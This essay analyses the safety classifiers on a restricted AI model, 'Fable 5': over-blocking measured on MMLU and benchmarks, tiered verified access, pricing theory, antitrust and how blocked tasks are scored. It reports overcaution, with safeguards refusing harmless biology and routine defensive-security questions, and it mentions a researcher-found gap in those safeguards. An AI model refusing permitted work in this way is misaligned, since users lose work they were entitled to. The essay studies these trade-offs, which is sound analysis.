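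The unsigned June test measured the problem with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, taking 15 from each of eight subjects. Each question went to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8 with the same instruction to reply with only a letter. Opus answered all 120. Fable's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%, including all 15 questions on high-school biology. They blocked 11 of the 15 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes, and the error message said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

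The author chose half of the subjects for being in or near biology and chemistry, so the 36% is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers met a block. The samples are also small. Even zero blocks in 15 questions is compatible with a true rate of around 20%. But the comparison with Opus rules out the questions and the testing software as the cause, and the result for high-school biology is too lopsided to be luck. That result also fits Anthropic's later statement that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology at launch.

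The zero for computer security is harder to interpret, because exam questions test knowledge, whereas defenders ask a model to work with real logs and code. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a security news outlet, that Fable 5 had sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. This was one expert's initial testing, without a count of how many tasks went through. But it is better evidence about defenders' experience than fifteen exam questions, because it concerns the work they do.

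Anthropic has since measured blocks on defensive work more systematically. It sampled security-related traffic from two older Opus models, had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of these each tested model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real traffic makes this a more realistic test than exam questions, but the sample would miss any defenders who had stopped bringing such work to Claude after repeated blocks.

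In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a model-routing company, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A rival might well emphasise the same complaint, and Perla gave no figures. But counts of blocked requests would miss this effect, because they leave out the work that customers stop sending.

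### The case for starting broad

Anthropic's main defence of the broad safeguards is that holding Fable back until it had built a precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Releasing the model with broad safeguards let users they didn't affect use it in the meantime.

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, and the narrower biology classifier arrived on 6 August. In between, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions such as what a lab result means. Delaying the release until the new classifier was ready would have left programmers, lawyers and analysts without a better model for two months, apart from the weeks in June when access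 was suspended anyway. Biologists would not have benefited from the delay, since they would have spent those months using Opus, the same model Fable's fallback sent them to.

The argument is weaker as a defence of how Anthropic treated those biologists after the launch. Customers can plan around a model they know is unavailable, but those with access to Fable may waste time finding out which questions it will answer, and may now also pay for the ones it refuses. Clear warnings reduce this waste, and Anthropic's advice against professional use in biology is unusually plain for a company describing its own product.

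Anthropic also broadened its safeguards. At the end of June, after researchers at Amazon had found a gap in Fable's security safeguards, it added a classifier that closed the gap in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also said that the gap had exposed only routine defensive work and that much weaker models could produce the same results. Programmers were therefore interrupted more often because Anthropic had closed a gap of little value to an attacker. But the US government had restricted access to the model because of the researchers' report, so Anthropic could hardly leave the gap open.

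The September relaxation cut security interventions in Claude Code by about 60% per session, but Anthropic still reserved three kinds of work for Opus: exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and searching compiled programs whose source code the user does not have. Anthropic restricts these searches on the grounds that defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often do not. The rule is crude, since a defender may need to inspect a supplier's program without its source code, but it at least relies on something the classifier can detect.

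The 85% and 60% reductions are Anthropic's own figures, and they describe average users. The reductions help a patient with a lab report and a programmer checking code for flaws, but they do little for the chemist. Anthropic still intends to block drug design on Fable, and a more accurate classifier would block it more reliably, so the chemist still needs verification.

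## Why sell the same model in more and less restricted versions?

Restricting Fable costs Anthropic money. It had to build the classifiers, has to run them on every conversation, and loses some of the business from drug companies and security firms. Companies in other industries also pay to disable parts of their own products, usually to charge some customers more. Fable and Mythos are the same price, so that motive explains little about them. Preventing harm to third parties explains much more, although it does not explain all of Anthropic's rules against competitors.

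### Damaged goods

In 1990 IBM brought out a cheaper version of its laser printer that was 50% slower. PC Magazine discovered that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) explains why a manufacturer might do this. It wants to charge more to customers who value the product more, but it can't tell who they are. If it also sells a worse version at a lower price, those customers will choose the better version and the others will buy the worse one.

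Suppose ten offices would each pay up to $100 for a program and $50 for a cut-down version, while ten home users would each pay up to $40 and $35 respectively. Extra copies cost nothing to make. If the company sells only the full version, it earns the most by charging $100, which brings in $1,000 from the offices and nothing from the home users. A price of $40 would attract all twenty customers but bring in only $800.

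Now the company adds the cut-down version at $34. That version is worth $16 more than its price to an office, so the company has to lower the full version to $84 to keep the offices from switching. It then earns $840 from the offices and $340 from the home users, or $1,180. The company earns $180 more, each office saves $16, and each home user gets a program worth a dollar more than it costs. Deneckere and McAfee proved that damaging a product can benefit the seller and every type of buyer in this way.

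Selling both versions isn't always profitable. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out exactly when it is. Let v be what a customer would pay for the full version, λ(v) what they would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable if the ratio (λ(v) − c)/(v − c) falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. In the example, the cut-down program keeps 87.5% of its value for a home user but only 50% for an office, so the ratio falls. If the damage halved the value for everyone, the company could charge home users at most $20 and offices at most $70, and would earn $900, less than it earned from the full version alone.

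The ideal damaged product therefore keeps its basic functions and loses the features that high-value customers need. McAfee's example is the cheap airline ticket that requires a Saturday night stay. Most holidaymakers hardly notice the requirement, but business travellers want to be home for the weekend and will pay more for a ticket without it.

### Why the price doesn't fit

Fable's restrictions come close to McAfee's ideal. Lawyers and most programmers lose very little, while a professional security tester loses the ability to write exploits. A seller that wanted to profit from this difference would charge the tester more for Mythos, but Anthropic charges the same for both. It also refuses to sell Mythos to customers who fail its checks, however much they offer. With damaged goods, anyone can buy either version, and the price difference leads different customers to choose different versions.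 Because Fable and Mythos cost the same, nobody would have a reason to choose Fable if Anthropic sold Mythos without a check.

Mythos Preview cost much more, but Anthropic offered other customers no cheaper version of it. When Fable went on sale, Anthropic cut the vetted partners' price by more than half. If Anthropic had been using Fable to charge customers according to what they would pay, it would have tried to keep the partners' price high.

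Equal prices don't rule out a commercial motive, because competition may have kept Anthropic from charging a premium. OpenAI also sells security models to approved customers, and premiums in this market can disappear quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language model prices, found that the premium for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fell from 83× to 0.51× within two quarters after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival.

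AI sellers do use ordinary versioning, but mainly by varying how much customers may use. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, studied a seller that offers token budgets to customers whose needs it cannot observe. They matched the menus to price plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and the software platform GitHub. An earlier version, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), covers the case of two types of customer. Unless the seller can capture the full value from both, it gives the high-value type the efficient amount and the other type less than the efficient amount. It does this to keep the high-value type from choosing the smaller plan, which is the same reason IBM slowed its cheaper printer.

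Anthropic's later changes to Fable don't show whether safety or pricing motivates the restrictions. The company now allows more everyday medical questions but still blocks drug design. A company that cared only about safety would do this, but so would one that wanted drug designers to pay more for another version. The equal prices and the identity checks are better evidence because a company concerned with safety would handle them differently from one trying to charge more.

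### Separating safe customers from dangerous ones

Charging a high price is a poor way to keep a dangerous ability from criminals. An extortionist who expects to make a million dollars from an attack may pay more for a model that writes good exploits than a hospital would pay to defend itself. The seller and the extortionist would both gain from the sale, while the hospital, which had no part in it, would be harmed. Economists call such a harm an externality. The seller can reduce it by verifying who customers are and what they do before selling them the less restricted version.

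Suppose a model has 950 general customers and 50 security professionals. Each general customer values the unrestricted version at 100 and the restricted one at 95. Each professional values the unrestricted version at 150 and the restricted one at 60. Selling the unrestricted version to everyone causes expected harm of 20 per customer, as it would if one customer in 10,000 did damage of 200,000. The restricted version causes no harm. Verification costs 30 per professional and, for simplicity, works perfectly.

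| Policy | Value to general customers | Value to professionals | Harm or verification cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted for everyone | 95,000 | 7,500 | 20,000 | 82,500 |
| Restricted for everyone | 90,250 | 3,000 | 0 | 93,250 |
| Restricted, with an unrestricted version for verified professionals | 90,250 | 7,500 | 1,500 | 96,250 |

The tiered policy is best here only because the expected harm is large. Compared with unrestricted sale, it leaves general customers worse off by 5 each, or 4,750 in total, and verification costs another 1,500. The total is 6,250, or 6.25 for each of the 1,000 customers. If expected harm fell below 6.25 per customer, selling the unrestricted version to everyone would be better.

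Most of that cost falls on customers who never apply for less restricted access. If frequent false positives reduced the restricted version's value to general customers from 95 to 90, selling the unrestricted version to everyone would be the better option whenever expected harm was below 11. A seller that wants to justify its tiers therefore gains more from making its classifiers more accurate than from making verification cheaper.

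Verification is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 90 per professional, which is how much more the less restricted version is worth to them. It also has to keep impostors out. The tiered policy gains only 3,000 over selling everyone the restricted version, so a single impostor who did more damage than that would wipe out the gain. This helps explain why Anthropic asks applicants for background checks, and why both Anthropic and OpenAI care so much about stolen accounts.

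This account fits most of the facts that the damaged-goods theory cannot explain. The versions have the same price because the seller isn't using price to sort customers. A customer approved for security work does not get the biology abilities, because being a trustworthy security tester is no evidence of being a trustworthy virologist.

### How much harm does a restriction prevent?

The weak point in the example is the figure of 20, which must exclude any harm that attackers could do with another model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the search for a substitute as a race. When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for another. They might develop or steal one, or find a foreign model that is good enough.

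In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute for the restricted model, and defenders wait 1.43 years. After a year, about 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one. Releasing the model at that point would give a new ability to a larger share of defenders than of attackers. A restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

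Opportunistic attackers can't steal or build a model, so a restriction keeps nearly all of the ability from them. Fable's filters are therefore likely to prevent more harm from amateurs than from a foreign intelligence agency. The size of that benefit depends on how much damage amateurs could do with a strong model.

Commey compared policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent controlled access was best in 18.3% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, and immediate release of the weights with removable safeguards in 43.6%. Release with minimal restrictions was best in the rest. Commey stresses that these percentages are not probabilities. They also depend heavily on the range of assumptions, and with wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases. Anthropic can't use these results to decide whether to restrict Fable, but they show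 what it would need to measure: how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, how much amateurs would misuse Fable, and how much defenders would do with it.

### Why a company would pay to protect strangers

The example adds up costs and benefits for everyone, but a company decides based on its own profits. Suppose it has to charge all customers one price. It can sell the unrestricted version to all 1,000 at 100 and earn 100,000. With tiers, it can charge at most 95 without losing the general customers, so it earns 95,000 and spends 1,500 on verification. Restricting the model costs the company 6,500, while the 20,000 of harm the restrictions prevent would have fallen mostly on other people.

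In Commey's model, a private developer subtracts from its profit only the share of harm it bears. Here the company would choose tiers only if it expected to bear at least 32.5% of the harm (6,500 ÷ 20,000).

Even if the company charged professionals their full 150, it would earn 97,750 before verification costs, still less than 100,000. Damaging the product doesn't pay in this case because the general customers, unlike the home users in the earlier example, would have bought the full version anyway.

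A company can bear some of the harm through lawsuits, lost customers or government action. It would probably bear much less than a third from lawsuits alone, because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used to write the exploit. Government action can cost the company far more than lawsuits, as the weeks-long suspension of Fable in June showed.

Anthropic decided to close the gap behind that suspension even though it considered the exposed abilities routine. This suggests that it restricts some requests to satisfy the government and protect its reputation, as well as to prevent harm. These aims usually call for the same restriction, but a company concerned only with its reputation would neglect serious harms that are hard to trace to it and block harmless answers that would look bad in a headline.

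### Scarce computing capacity

Anthropic might also restrict a model because it can't serve everyone who wants it. For Fable's launch, Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks at first because of limited capacity.

But a shortage of computing power doesn't explain the subject filters. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a security question should take about as much computing power on either. A company short of capacity would raise its price or limit how much each customer could use, whatever the subject, as Anthropic did with subscribers. Sending blocked requests to a smaller model may save some capacity, but this doesn't happen in most sessions, and the classifiers also use computing power.

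Limited capacity is a more plausible reason for keeping Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations in April. Its price was high, as one would expect if the model was expensive to run or in short supply. But a shortage alone would not explain why Anthropic chose organisations that defend important software rather than those that would pay most.

### Rules against competitors

Some of Anthropic's conditions protect Anthropic itself. For example, it bans using Claude to build any competing product or service, including AI models. Google forbids using its developer services to build models that compete with those services, and OpenAI forbids using its models' output to build competing models. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, notes that Anthropic's wording is broad enough to cover applications as well as models. A company that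 uses Claude to power a legal or financial app could be in breach if Anthropic sells something similar.

Anthropic has cut off customers who threatened its business. In April 2025 it cut off Windsurf, the maker of a coding app that ran on Claude, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. In August it cut off OpenAI, which had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its release. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which was using Claude through the coding tool Cursor to speed up its own model development.

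All three cases involved a rival model developer, so they don't show that Anthropic uses the clause against ordinary app makers. But Brookings notes that Anthropic was then building up its own coding tool, Claude Code, for the same customers Windsurf wanted. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov argues that app makers can't know in advance whether they are competitors. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general work assistant, connects to more software every month. Harvey and Legora, which sell legal software built on Claude, now compete with Cowork's legal features.

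The safety argument for excluding rivals is strongest for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival can distil Fable to gain some of its abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them. Anthropic has caught large-scale attempts to do this, and it argues that they could spread nearly the same abilities to models without its safeguards. If so, distillation would undermine the system of tiers, because an attacker could use the copy instead of applying for Mythos.

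Commey's model gives a rough idea of the effect. Distillation is one of several routes by which attackers find substitutes, and the rates of these routes add up. If distillation accounted for 0.30 of the attackers' baseline rate of 0.95 per year, closing that route would lengthen their average wait from 1.05 years to 1.54. The delay would also protect Anthropic's sales, so the rule alone isn't enough to tell which motive matters more.

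The safety case is weaker for Fable's restriction on building frontier language models, part of which Anthropic at first hid from customers. No verification programme covers model builders, however careful they are. Anthropic is itself in the race to build frontier models, which weakens the argument that any help with them speeds up a dangerous race. The safety case for stopping a company from building legal software is weaker still, because a contract-review app hardly helps anyone carry out an attack.

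### The antitrust argument

Antitrust economists worry about a company that sells something its rivals need while also competing with them, because it can gain by giving the rivals a worse version. They call this vertical foreclosure. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applies the idea to a developer that sells access to its model and also sells its own apps. The developer profits from giving rival apps worse service when

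α · m · s₀ · [(1 − s₀) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is what the developer gains when users move to its own app. It depends on how much an app's quality depends on the model (α), the profit margin (m) and market share (s₀) of the developer's app, and each rival's market share (s). The right side is what the developer loses in model sales when rivals leave. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival enters the market (ρ), how strongly rivals react to worse service (η) and the quality of the service they get (q).

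Suppose the developer's app has half the market, each rival has a tenth, m is 0.5 and α is 0.7. The left side is 0.105. If p is 0.15 and ρ, η and q are all 0.5, the right side is 0.075, so the developer profits from giving rivals worse service. If p rises to 0.25, the right side becomes 0.125 and the developer no longer does. A developer that earns a lot from selling access loses more if it drives customers away.

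Besanson considers Anthropic's incentive to favour its own products weak in the consumer market because the company earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers. The incentive is stronger in coding, where Claude Code competes with apps that depend on Claude. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic had favoured its own tool. His calculations rely on many assumed values, so they are useful for comparing incentives but not for proving misconduct.

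After Mythos Preview was released, Besanson added a separate analysis of restricted models. A developer gains more from shutting customers out (foreclosure) when the restricted model is much more capable than the public one, and when a larger share of customers is excluded. Besanson put the excluded share at 95%, which must be too low. The paper counts more than 300,000 business customers and about 12 partners, so Anthropic excluded over 99.9% of customers. The correction hardly changes the result, because 95% is already close to the maximum.

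If Anthropic meant Project Glasswing to exclude rivals, it was odd to give Mythos Preview to Google and Microsoft, two of its largest competitors. Anthropic has since opened Mythos to verified individuals, so it now excludes a smaller share of potential users.

The current rules for security products fit the antitrust argument better. Anthropic's own code scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos, but other security companies can't yet sell a product that lets clients prompt the model. Anthropic has a reasonable safety argument, since it controls what its own scanner does and can't easily control someone else's. The safety argument would be more convincing if Anthropic let competitors offer Mythos under the same limits as Claude Security.

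Besanson accepts that giving only a few partners access to a dangerous ability can benefit society, and proposes setting conditions in advance to distinguish such restrictions from foreclosure of rivals. Developers would also have to disclose how their tiers work. In a companion paper, also titled *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), Besanson and Celani propose requiring developers to give rivals equal service, be open about how they route requests and offer non-discriminatory terms. These duties would apply only to companies that evidence shows to be gatekeepers.

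US law currently offers excluded rivals little help. Brookings explains that even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with its competitors, and that a general duty not to discriminate would need a new law. But in March 2026, a coding app that lost Claude could switch to a similarly capable model from OpenAI or Google, or to a cheaper Chinese one. In August, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that competition among model developers already looked healthy and that he was more worried about chips, power and construction (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

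These alternatives are less useful to customers who need restricted abilities. A coding app can change suppliers, but a security company that fails Anthropic's checks may fail OpenAI's too. Brookings also warns that the main developers could all enforce their rules against competitors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025.

The three companies already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect distillation attempts that break their terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This cooperation can make everyone safer, but it also helps three dominant companies keep out a cheaper competitor. Too much suspicion from regulators may discourage useful safety work, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that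 the threat of antitrust scrutiny may already deter leading developers from working together. Regulators could reasonably allow companies to share evidence of attacks while forbidding them to agree on which app makers to cut off.

### Who gains from early access

Organisations with early access gain most directly, as Mosk's comparison suggested, and their customers benefit too. People without access can also benefit. When a partner repairs a flaw in widely used open-source software, anyone who installs the update is safer.

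Early access helps only if the partners act in time. In Commey's model, they have to put their defences in place before attackers find a substitute and before any public release. With the baseline values, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average to act and attackers need three months to find a substitute, the same head start succeeds 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

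A developer that offers defenders a less restricted model has to choose which of them get it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, separates "keystone defenders" from critical organisations with immature security. Most of the organisations chosen for Project Glasswing belong to the first group, including Microsoft and Google. They can act quickly, and their software runs on a great many machines. A small hospital or water company may need more help, but it has fewer people to install fixes and may struggle to meet the security requirements for access.

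Totals like those in the earlier table can hide large losses for the people a policy excludes. Suppose that 20 of the 50 professionals are honest but can't pass verification because their firms are too new or they live in the wrong country. The tiered policy's net value falls by only about 1%, from 96,250 to 95,050, and it is still the best of the three. But each excluded professional loses 90, or 60% of what the unrestricted model was worth to them. If they compete for clients with the 30 who passed, they may lose their business as well.

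Delayed access also puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. They could apply for Mythos only about six months after the large companies got it, which gave those companies time to learn to use the model and win clients with it.

Other countries benefit when an American company fixes software they also use, but a company like Microsoft is unlikely to check a tax system that only one small country runs. Commey makes a similar point about defenders in general, arguing that additional maintainers protect different programs, in different languages and under different laws, and that giving the same few companies more access doesn't replace them.

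Denying a country access to Mythos is hardest to justify when its likely attacker already has an equivalent model, because the restriction leaves the country's defenders worse off without hindering the attacker. In Commey's analysis, restriction is then justified only if the misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh what the defenders lose. Better downloadable models would give those defenders another option, but amateurs could use them too.

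## What does a benchmark score measure when the model on sale is restricted?

The benefit of access to a restricted model depends on how much better it is than the models everyone can use. Buyers, journalists and governments usually judge this from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. But a model with safeguards can get several scores on the same benchmark.

GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 answered 94.1% of them correctly. Vals AI, a company that tests models, got two results for Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked, and 55.56% when Vals counted every block as a wrong answer. The higher score put Fable second in Vals's ranking and the lower one put it 94th, according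 to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

All three scores can be right because they measure different things. The 94.1% is what the underlying model can do. The 93.18% is roughly what a chemist could have expected in June from Anthropic's apps, which switch to Opus automatically. The 55.56% is what the chemist's employer could have expected if it used Fable through the API without setting up a fallback.

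### Testing the model and testing the product

A model-level evaluation tests the underlying model with the relevant safeguards removed. It suits people who want to know how fast AI is improving, what an attacker could do after getting past the classifiers, or what a vetted customer would receive. A product-level evaluation tests what a customer receives, with blocks and fallbacks in place. It suits a company deciding whether Fable is worth its price.

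For the tests in its June system card, Anthropic chose between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "depending on context" and marked which one it had tested. As a result, some scores exist only for Mythos, some only for Fable, and a few for both.

Even Mythos still has restraints, because Anthropic also trains the model itself to refuse some harmful requests. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions without that training for some safety tests. The training hardly affects scores on ordinary coding or mathematics benchmarks, since they don't include the kinds of requests it teaches models to refuse.

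### Where both versions have a score

The most useful scores are those available for both versions. The two have the same weights, so any difference in score must come from the safeguards, from chance or from differences in how Anthropic ran the test. The table gives Anthropic's percentages from June, with Opus 4.8 for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
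| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software problems | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding tasks in a command line | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On the first three benchmarks, the safeguards lower Fable's score by at most half a point. A company that wants a model to fix ordinary bugs can therefore treat the Mythos score as a good estimate of Fable's performance. The Decoder, a news site about AI, mistakenly credited Fable with the 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro that Anthropic's card reports for Mythos, but the error was no more than a third of a point.

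The same mistake would matter more on Terminal-Bench, where Mythos beat Opus by 5.3 points but Fable beat it by only 1.6. The safeguards therefore removed about 70% of the advantage over Opus, which cost half as much per token.

They also affected the comparison with OpenAI. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% when it ran in Codex, 4.6 points behind Mythos but only 0.9 behind Fable. Two testers can differ by more than 0.9 points even when they use the same setup. With test software other than Codex, the benchmark's maintainers measured GPT-5.5 at 81%, and Anthropic measured it at 83% using that same software and settings. Anthropic's results are therefore decent evidence that Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 at these tasks, but weak evidence that Fable was.

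### What happened in the blocked trials

Anthropic ran each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks five times, for 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, or 93 of them, a safeguard blocked the model and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Anthropic published the overall score but not a separate one for those 93 trials. It can be estimated by assuming that Fable scored 88%, the same as Mythos, in the trials without a block. If x is the average score in the blocked trials, then

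0.791 × 88 + 0.209 × x = 84.3

and x is about 70.

Opus scored 82.7% when it did every task from the beginning but averaged about 70% on the trials it took over, which looks bad for fallback. One explanation is that switching models partway through a task hurts performance, because Opus inherits files, half-finished code and a plan from another model and may misunderstand them.

But the calculation doesn't prove this, because the blocked tasks may be harder. Opus's 82.7% is an average over all the tasks, and it may have scored much lower on the ones that trigger a security classifier. The 88% is also an assumption. If the blocked tasks are harder than average, Fable probably scored more than 88% on the others, which would put the true figure for the blocked trials below 70%.

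A better comparison is between Fable and Mythos on the same tasks. If the two performed equally in the trials without a block, the whole 3.7-point difference came from the 20.9% of trials with one. Fable must then have scored about 18 points below Mythos in those trials (3.7 ÷ 0.209), however hard the tasks were.

Whether the switch itself caused any of that loss depends on how Opus alone would have done on the same tasks. If Opus is 5.3 points worse than Mythos on every kind of task, using Opus explains only 5.3 of the 18 points, and the switch may explain the rest. If Opus instead matches Mythos on ordinary tasks and its whole deficit comes from the tasks that trigger the classifier, it would be about 25 points worse on those (5.3 ÷ 0.209), which is more than enough to explain the loss without any damage from switching. In that case, switching late would have been better than using Opus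 from the start, because Fable had already done part of the work.

Anthropic could settle the question by publishing Opus's score on the tasks where Fable was blocked. With 445 trials for each version, chance alone could also easily produce a difference of a point or two, so the 18 points could really be 10 or 25.

The difference reappeared with the next models. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and that Anthropic, in a footnote, attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The gap had grown from 3.7 points in June, even though Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. With 89 tasks, the increase may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that coders who work in a command line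 were losing less than before.

### Scores that exist for only one version

Some scores are missing because a safeguard blocks the test. In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The rules forbid decompiling the program, but Fable's cyber classifiers block this kind of task anyway, so Anthropic published no separate Fable score. Mythos passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many rounds of work it had, and Opus 4.8 passed between 79% and 88%.

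A customer can still estimate Fable's score. If the classifiers block every task at the start, Fable should score about the same as Opus when Opus takes over, and would score zero without a fallback. The Mythos score shows only what the customer would get if Anthropic approved them for a less restricted version.

The gap is also large in science. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos got 46.1% and Opus 4.8 got 40%, but Anthropic reported no score for Fable. Anthropic wrote in the card's summary that Fable performs like Opus where its classifiers trigger. Fable's biology safeguards were then at their broadest, so a biologist who bought it should have expected close to 40%, at twice the price of Opus. But a biologist who read only the results table would have seen the higher score for Mythos and a dash for Fable.

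Anthropic also gave only Mythos scores for several mathematics and physics tests, where Fable's safeguards are less likely to interfere. A missing Fable score may therefore mean only that Anthropic saw no point in running an expensive test twice, rather than that the safeguards blocked answers.

Other companies have also produced product-level results for Fable. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured it on its own coding benchmark, and the data company Surge AI measured it on questions about long professional documents. Andon Labs had it draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. These results are more useful to most buyers because someone other than the seller produced them.

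Two benchmark scores with similar names may not be comparable, because they can come from different tasks. On a benchmark of legal work, Mythos scored 16.9% on the public set of tasks, while Fable scored 13.3% on a private set held by Harvey, the legal software company. The 3.6-point difference probably comes from the tasks rather than from Anthropic's safeguards, which have little to do with legal work.

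Comparing scores from different testers causes the same problem. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Anthropic reported 59% for Mythos without tools, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 53% for Fable, with Opus answering the 9% of questions that Fable's safeguards blocked. The blocks can't plausibly explain the whole six-point gap, since Fable would have had to lose about 67 points on those questions. Artificial Analysis also scored Opus 4.8 almost four points lower than Anthropic did, and a fallback can't explain that difference because Opus had none. It is fairer to compare each model's lead over Opus under the same tester. Mythos led by 9.2 points in Anthropic's tests and Fable by a little over 7 in Artificial Analysis's, so the safeguards may have lowered Fable's score by about two points.

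### Three ways to score a block

When a model's safeguards block a task, the tester still has to record a result for it. Suppose Fable's safeguards block ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks. Fable gets 72 of the other 90 right, and Opus gets six of the ten blocked ones right.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count each block as a failure | 72 ÷ 100 | 72% |
| Drop the blocked tasks | 72 ÷ 90 | 80% |
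| Let Opus answer them | (72 + 6) ÷ 100 | 78% |

In general, let b be the share of tasks blocked, p the main model's accuracy on the rest, and q the fallback model's accuracy on the blocked tasks. The three scores are then (1 − b)p, p, and (1 − b)p + bq.

A hypothetical rival never blocks a task and gets 76 of the 100 right. It beats Fable if blocks count as failures and loses under the other two rules. Of its right answers, 72 are on the 90 tasks that Fable answered and four are on the other ten, so the two models are level at 80% on the tasks both attempted. Dropping the blocked tasks from Fable's score alone therefore gives Fable a four-point lead that comes only from scoring the models on different tasks. With fallback, Fable leads by two points because Opus got six of the ten blocked tasks right and the rival got four.

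Dropping tasks also rewards a seller for blocking hard ones. If a classifier happened to block the questions a model was most likely to get wrong, the model's score would rise while the product became less useful. A tester who drops tasks should drop the same tasks for every model in the comparison.

Counting blocks as failures is accurate for customers who use the API without a fallback, and it shows where the blocks are, which a score with fallback may not. It can seem unfair to Anthropic, which intends some of the blocks and supplies another model to answer.

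The GPQA results show that a fallback model can completely hide refusals. Opus answered the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked, which added 37.6 points to Fable's score. If Opus got about 93% of those questions right, the safeguards must have blocked about 40% of the test. Dropping the blocked questions would also have left Fable with a score of about 93%. A chemist who saw only the score with the fallback, or only the score without the blocked questions, could not tell that the model they were paying for had refused about two in five questions.

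For most buyers, the score with fallback is the best single number because it comes closest to what they will get if they set the product up properly. Readers also need the share of blocked tasks. It is better still to also publish the score with blocks counted as failures, as Vals does, because readers can then see how much of the result depends on a second model.

### What independent testers do

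Outside testers could not avoid the problem by testing Mythos, because in June Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Artificial Analysis tested Fable before its release, with Anthropic's support, and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable's safeguards blocked. Opus answered on about 8% of tasks. Artificial Analysis published the result, 64.9 on its Intelligence Index (an average of ten benchmarks), as a score for Fable with fallback. It was the highest score of any model, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5.

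The rule for scoring blocked tasks probably determined the size of that lead. Opus 4.8 scored about 3.5 points below Fable on the index. If it was also 3.5 points worse on the blocked tasks, the fallback lowered Fable's score by about 0.3 points. If Artificial Analysis had counted those tasks as failures, Fable would have lost about five points and been roughly level with GPT-5.5. These estimates are rough because the index averages benchmarks instead of tasks and the blocks were mostly in science.

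Vals's results show that the rule does not always matter so much. Fable's overall score on the Vals Index was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% with blocks counted as failures. Few of its tasks trigger the safeguards, so the overall score did not collapse as the GPQA score did. An average is useful to customers whose work resembles the mix of tests behind it, but few chemists do work like that.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, separates the tasks that Fable completed alone from those where Opus took over. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. When Opus took over from Fable, the pass rate was 17.6%. That is no worse than Opus's own score, which is some evidence that switching does not do great damage, although the tasks were different.

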